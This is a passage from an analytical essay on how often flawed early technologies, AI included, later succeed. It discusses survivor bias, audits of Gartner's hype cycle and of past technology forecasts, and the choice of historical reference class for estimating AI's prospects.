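Rapid improvement is much stronger evidence in this example, because 15 of the 19 flawed successes showed it and only 15 of the 78 flawed failures did. The likelihood ratio is 4.1, and the chance of success rises to 50%. That estimate depends heavily on how many failures also improved rapidly. If 39 of the 78 had done so, the chance would be only 28%. Developers usually choose which measurements to publish, so even a technology that will eventually fail may have one published measurement that shows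 rapid improvement.

### What people remember

If 20 of 100 technologies succeed, and people remember 18 of the successes but only 8 of the 80 failures, then 69% of the technologies they remember succeeded. In a passage quoted by the cryptocurrency critic David Gerard, the investor Michael Mullany calls this survivor bias and says successful technologies are easier to remember because we are surrounded by them.

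Collections of foolish predictions have a similar problem. Suppose sceptics dismiss 10 of the 20 successes and 70 of the 80 failures. Seven out of eight of their dismissals are right, but a book of famous mistakes will contain only the ten wrong ones, because few people reprint correct dismissals of obscure products.

Sceptics have their own list of technologies that never lived up to their promises. The Economist's *Artificial intelligence is losing hype*, from August 2024, mentions Web3, carbon nanotubes and the idea that everyone would have a 3D printer at home. But successful technologies also miss early predictions. In the 1990s, futurologists predicted that everyone would be doing all their shopping online within a couple of years, and 135 big internet companies failed after the market crashed in 2000. Suppose 20 of 100 technologies succeed, and 18 of those successes and 76 of the 80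 failures missed a promised date. A missed date would then lower the chance of success only from 20% to 19%, though it would be a better reason to distrust the next promised date.

Karpf raises a more interesting objection in the 2023 essay *Two Failure Modes of Emerging Technologies*. A new technology can spread widely without losing the faults that people often assume are temporary. Karpf considers comparing AI to the blood-testing company Theranos but admits that an image generator is "far more real" than Theranos's machines ever were. "Big data" is a closer match, because government agencies put automated systems in charge of welfare services even though the data were poor. The invented set counts every technology as a success or a failure, so it has no category for such cases.

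Arguments about whether long-range forecasting is possible tend to be just as selective. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, found that people who think it is possible cite a few old forecasts that look prescient, and skeptics cite a few that failed badly. A fairer test needs a list of forecasts compiled before the results were known.

### Audits of the hype cycle

Since 1995, the research firm Gartner has published charts that place new technologies on a curve called the hype cycle. Expectations rise to a peak, fall into a "trough of disillusionment" and then recover as the technology becomes productive. Gartner says technologies often take three to five years to move through the cycle, "but some fall off along the way".

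Mullany reviewed Gartner's old hype cycle charts in *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016), a LinkedIn article reprinted in Machine Learning Times. The 1995 chart included object-oriented programming, which became so common that people stopped noticing it, and emergent computing, which disappeared. It also showed speech recognition as nearly mature, decades too early. More than 200 technologies had appeared on the charts by 2016, over 50 of them for only one year. Very few had gone through the stages in order, and Gartner had missed the early growth of most of the important ones.

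The Economist's 2024 article extended Mullany's work and estimated that about a fifth of technologies went through the whole cycle and reached wide use, and that six in ten of those that fell into the trough did not recover. If both figures describe the same set, then out of every 100 technologies, 50 fell into the trough, 20 recovered and 30 did not. The other 50 include successes such as cloud computing, which spread without a slump, but the article doesn't count how many. The overall success rate could be anywhere from 20% to 70%.

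Gartner's charts are also a selective sample of technologies. According to Gerard, smartphones first appeared on the charts in 2006, already on the recovering part of the curve, while other technologies disappeared between editions. Adding a technology once it is doing well raises the apparent success rate, and dropping one without explanation makes failures harder to count.

It is also unclear how Gartner decides where a technology belongs on the curve. In *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, Steinert and Leifer (2010) looked at 46 energy technologies on Gartner's charts from 2003 to 2009. For three of them (tidal power, solar panels and a type of coal plant), they compared the charts with counts of news articles and internet searches. They strongly criticised Gartner's method and advised the company to base it on a mathematical model. In *The hype cycle model*, Dedehayir and Steinert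 (2016) found inconsistencies in Gartner's records.

Even an accurate chart would show what people expect of a technology, not how well it works. In The Economist's *Welcome to the AI trough of disillusionment*, a Gartner analyst says that many bosses are sliding into the trough over generative AI, though ChatGPT's weekly users had just doubled in a few months, to 800 million. The magazine's gloomier 2024 article reported that only 5.1% of American companies were using AI, down from 5.4% earlier that year, and suggested "easy come, easy go" as a guide to AI's future. Use has grown a great deal since then. One recovery doesn't refute an estimate that four in ten technologies recover, but it does show that the estimate is little help in predicting whether a particular technology will.

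### Audits of old forecasts

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they considered very likely by 2000. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked eight experts to rate each one on a five-point scale, from "Bingo" for a remarkable prediction that came true to "What?" for a baffling one. About 45% of the forecasts counted as accurate, meaning their average rating was at least "Okay", the second-best grade. The experts gave some of their best ratings to cheap worldwide communication and the use of computers throughout business, and some of their worst to human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

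Kahn and Wiener had expected to do much better. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates, though it isn't clear that they meant this as a success rate. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, points to a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations, for which they would have accepted odds of up to five to one (an 83% chance). They must have thought the first 100 were likelier than that, so they were very overconfident.

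Later audits have found very different hit rates. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) examines forecasts that gave a date. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports how ten senior US Army scientists assessed 81 forecasts from the 1990s about military technology in 2020. It also describes a 1981 exercise on the future of mental health care.

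| Audit | Forecasts | What counted as right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 innovations, 33 years ahead | Average rating of "Okay" or better | About 45% |
| Mental health care | 18 scenarios, 30 years ahead | Occurred, or failed to occur, as predicted | 72% |
| Fye and colleagues | Dated events, up to 10 years ahead | Happened close to the stated year | 38–39% |
| Fye and colleagues | Dated events, 11 or more years ahead | Happened close to the stated year | 14% |
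| Kott and Perconti | 81 military technologies, 20–30 years ahead | Tested, on sale or in use by 2020 | 76% |

Much of the gap between 14% and 76% could come from different definitions of success. Fye and colleagues allowed an error of 30% of the forecast's length. For a 1995 forecast that a technology would arrive in 2020, that is 7.5 years, so the forecast would be wrong if the technology arrived in 2008 and right if it arrived in 2025. Kott and Perconti asked only whether the technology existed by 2020, so they would count the 2008 arrival as a success and the 2025 arrival as a failure. They also counted a technology as existing if it had a fully tested prototype or was in experimental use in any country, even if it was not widely used.

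Forecasters therefore seem much better at predicting what will be possible than at predicting when. Muehlhauser had a similar impression from reading old predictions. *Futurism's Track Record* describes futurists as far better than educated opinion at judging what technology could eventually do, but often too early with their dates.

Fye and colleagues tested nine features of forecasts and found that only the method and time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) reports that, in a related audit for the US Defense Department, forecasts based on quantitative trends predicted timing better than those based on expert judgement.

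Accuracy also varies with the subject of the forecast. In Albright's audit, about 80% of the forecasts on computers and communication were right, compared with 50% or less in each of the other eight fields. Kott and Perconti found an average accuracy of 87% for technologies that gather or process information and 65% for those with physical effects, such as guns and vehicles. Albright thinks computing was easier to forecast because its rising capability and falling cost were already visible in 1967. If so, those trends are a real counterpart to the rapid improvement in the invented example.

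Other evidence on how accuracy varies by field is less consistent. A textbook section, *Learning from Past Forecasts and Assessments*, reports hit rates ranging from 18% for 22 forecasts about housing to 78% for 18 about new materials, with a median of 45%. Materials had the highest hit rate there but were among the fields at 50% or less in Albright's audit. With only 18 materials forecasts, each one changes the hit rate by more than five percentage points.

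All these hit rates depend on how hard the forecasts were, and nobody asked a comparison group to predict the same things at the time. Many forecasts were also too vague to score. Muehlhauser cites a 1964 prediction that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, which is right or wrong depending on what "reliable" means. "AI will soon be useful" is vague in the same way. Kott and Perconti add that they couldn't count the important technologies that nobody predicted in their audit.

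We can't use the audits to fill in the table of 100 technologies with real numbers, either. Kahn and Wiener chose innovations they thought very likely, and many of these had no first version in 1967. Their 45% hit rate for such innovations may be quite different from the success rate of flawed early products.

### What to compare language models with

A starting estimate from history requires a reference class, the group of past cases that AI supposedly resembles. Computing is an obvious choice because language models run on chips, whose progress is easy to measure. Of the classes with real data, it is also the one that makes AI's prospects look best. The economist John Kay writes that anyone in 1966 who had projected past progress in materials, transport or medicines would have expected far more than happened. Electronics was the exception, and Kay suspects that it has misled people about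 how fast everything else is changing.

Others compare AI with steam power or electricity, which economists call general-purpose technologies because they spread through the economy and change how other industries work. These examples can't show how likely AI is to succeed, because technologies usually get this label by spreading, which makes their success rate 100% by definition. They are more informative about delays, such as the decades factories took to reorganise around electric motors.

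Earlier AI is the least encouraging precedent. Excitement in the 1960s over programs such as the chatbot ELIZA gave way to a slump in the 1970s, and another slump followed in the 1990s. If both booms count as failures, a standard correction called Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance of success at one in four rather than zero, by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. But the estimate changes if one counts tasks instead of booms, since speech recognition and machine translation both eventually succeeded.

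The next table starts from each class and then applies the likelihood ratio of 4.1 from the invented example.

| Reference class | Starting chance | After evidence of rapid improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier AI booms | 25% | 58% |
| Technologies in Gartner's trough | 40% | 73% |
| Kahn and Wiener's whole list | 45% | 77% |
| Their forecasts on computers and communication | 80% | 80% |
| General-purpose technologies | 100% | 100% |

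The figure for computing stays at 80%. If Albright is right, it is already high because of rapid improvement, so multiplying by 4.1 would count the same evidence twice. Without the last row, the starting estimates are 55 points apart and the final ones 22, so the choice of class matters less as one learns more about AI itself.

These classes also define success differently, and language models have already succeeded by the standard of wide use. The open question is whether AI will become reliable at jobs it now does badly, and the record of earlier AI models is a better guide to that than the history of railways or nylon.

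The Remote Labor Index provides a small sample for estimating how often flawed AI work is followed by success, because researchers chose its freelance projects before the newest models existed. If Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on the few projects that the best agent had completed thirteen months earlier, it also succeeded on about 40% of the projects that agent had failed. This rate comes from only one kind of job in a period of very fast progress.
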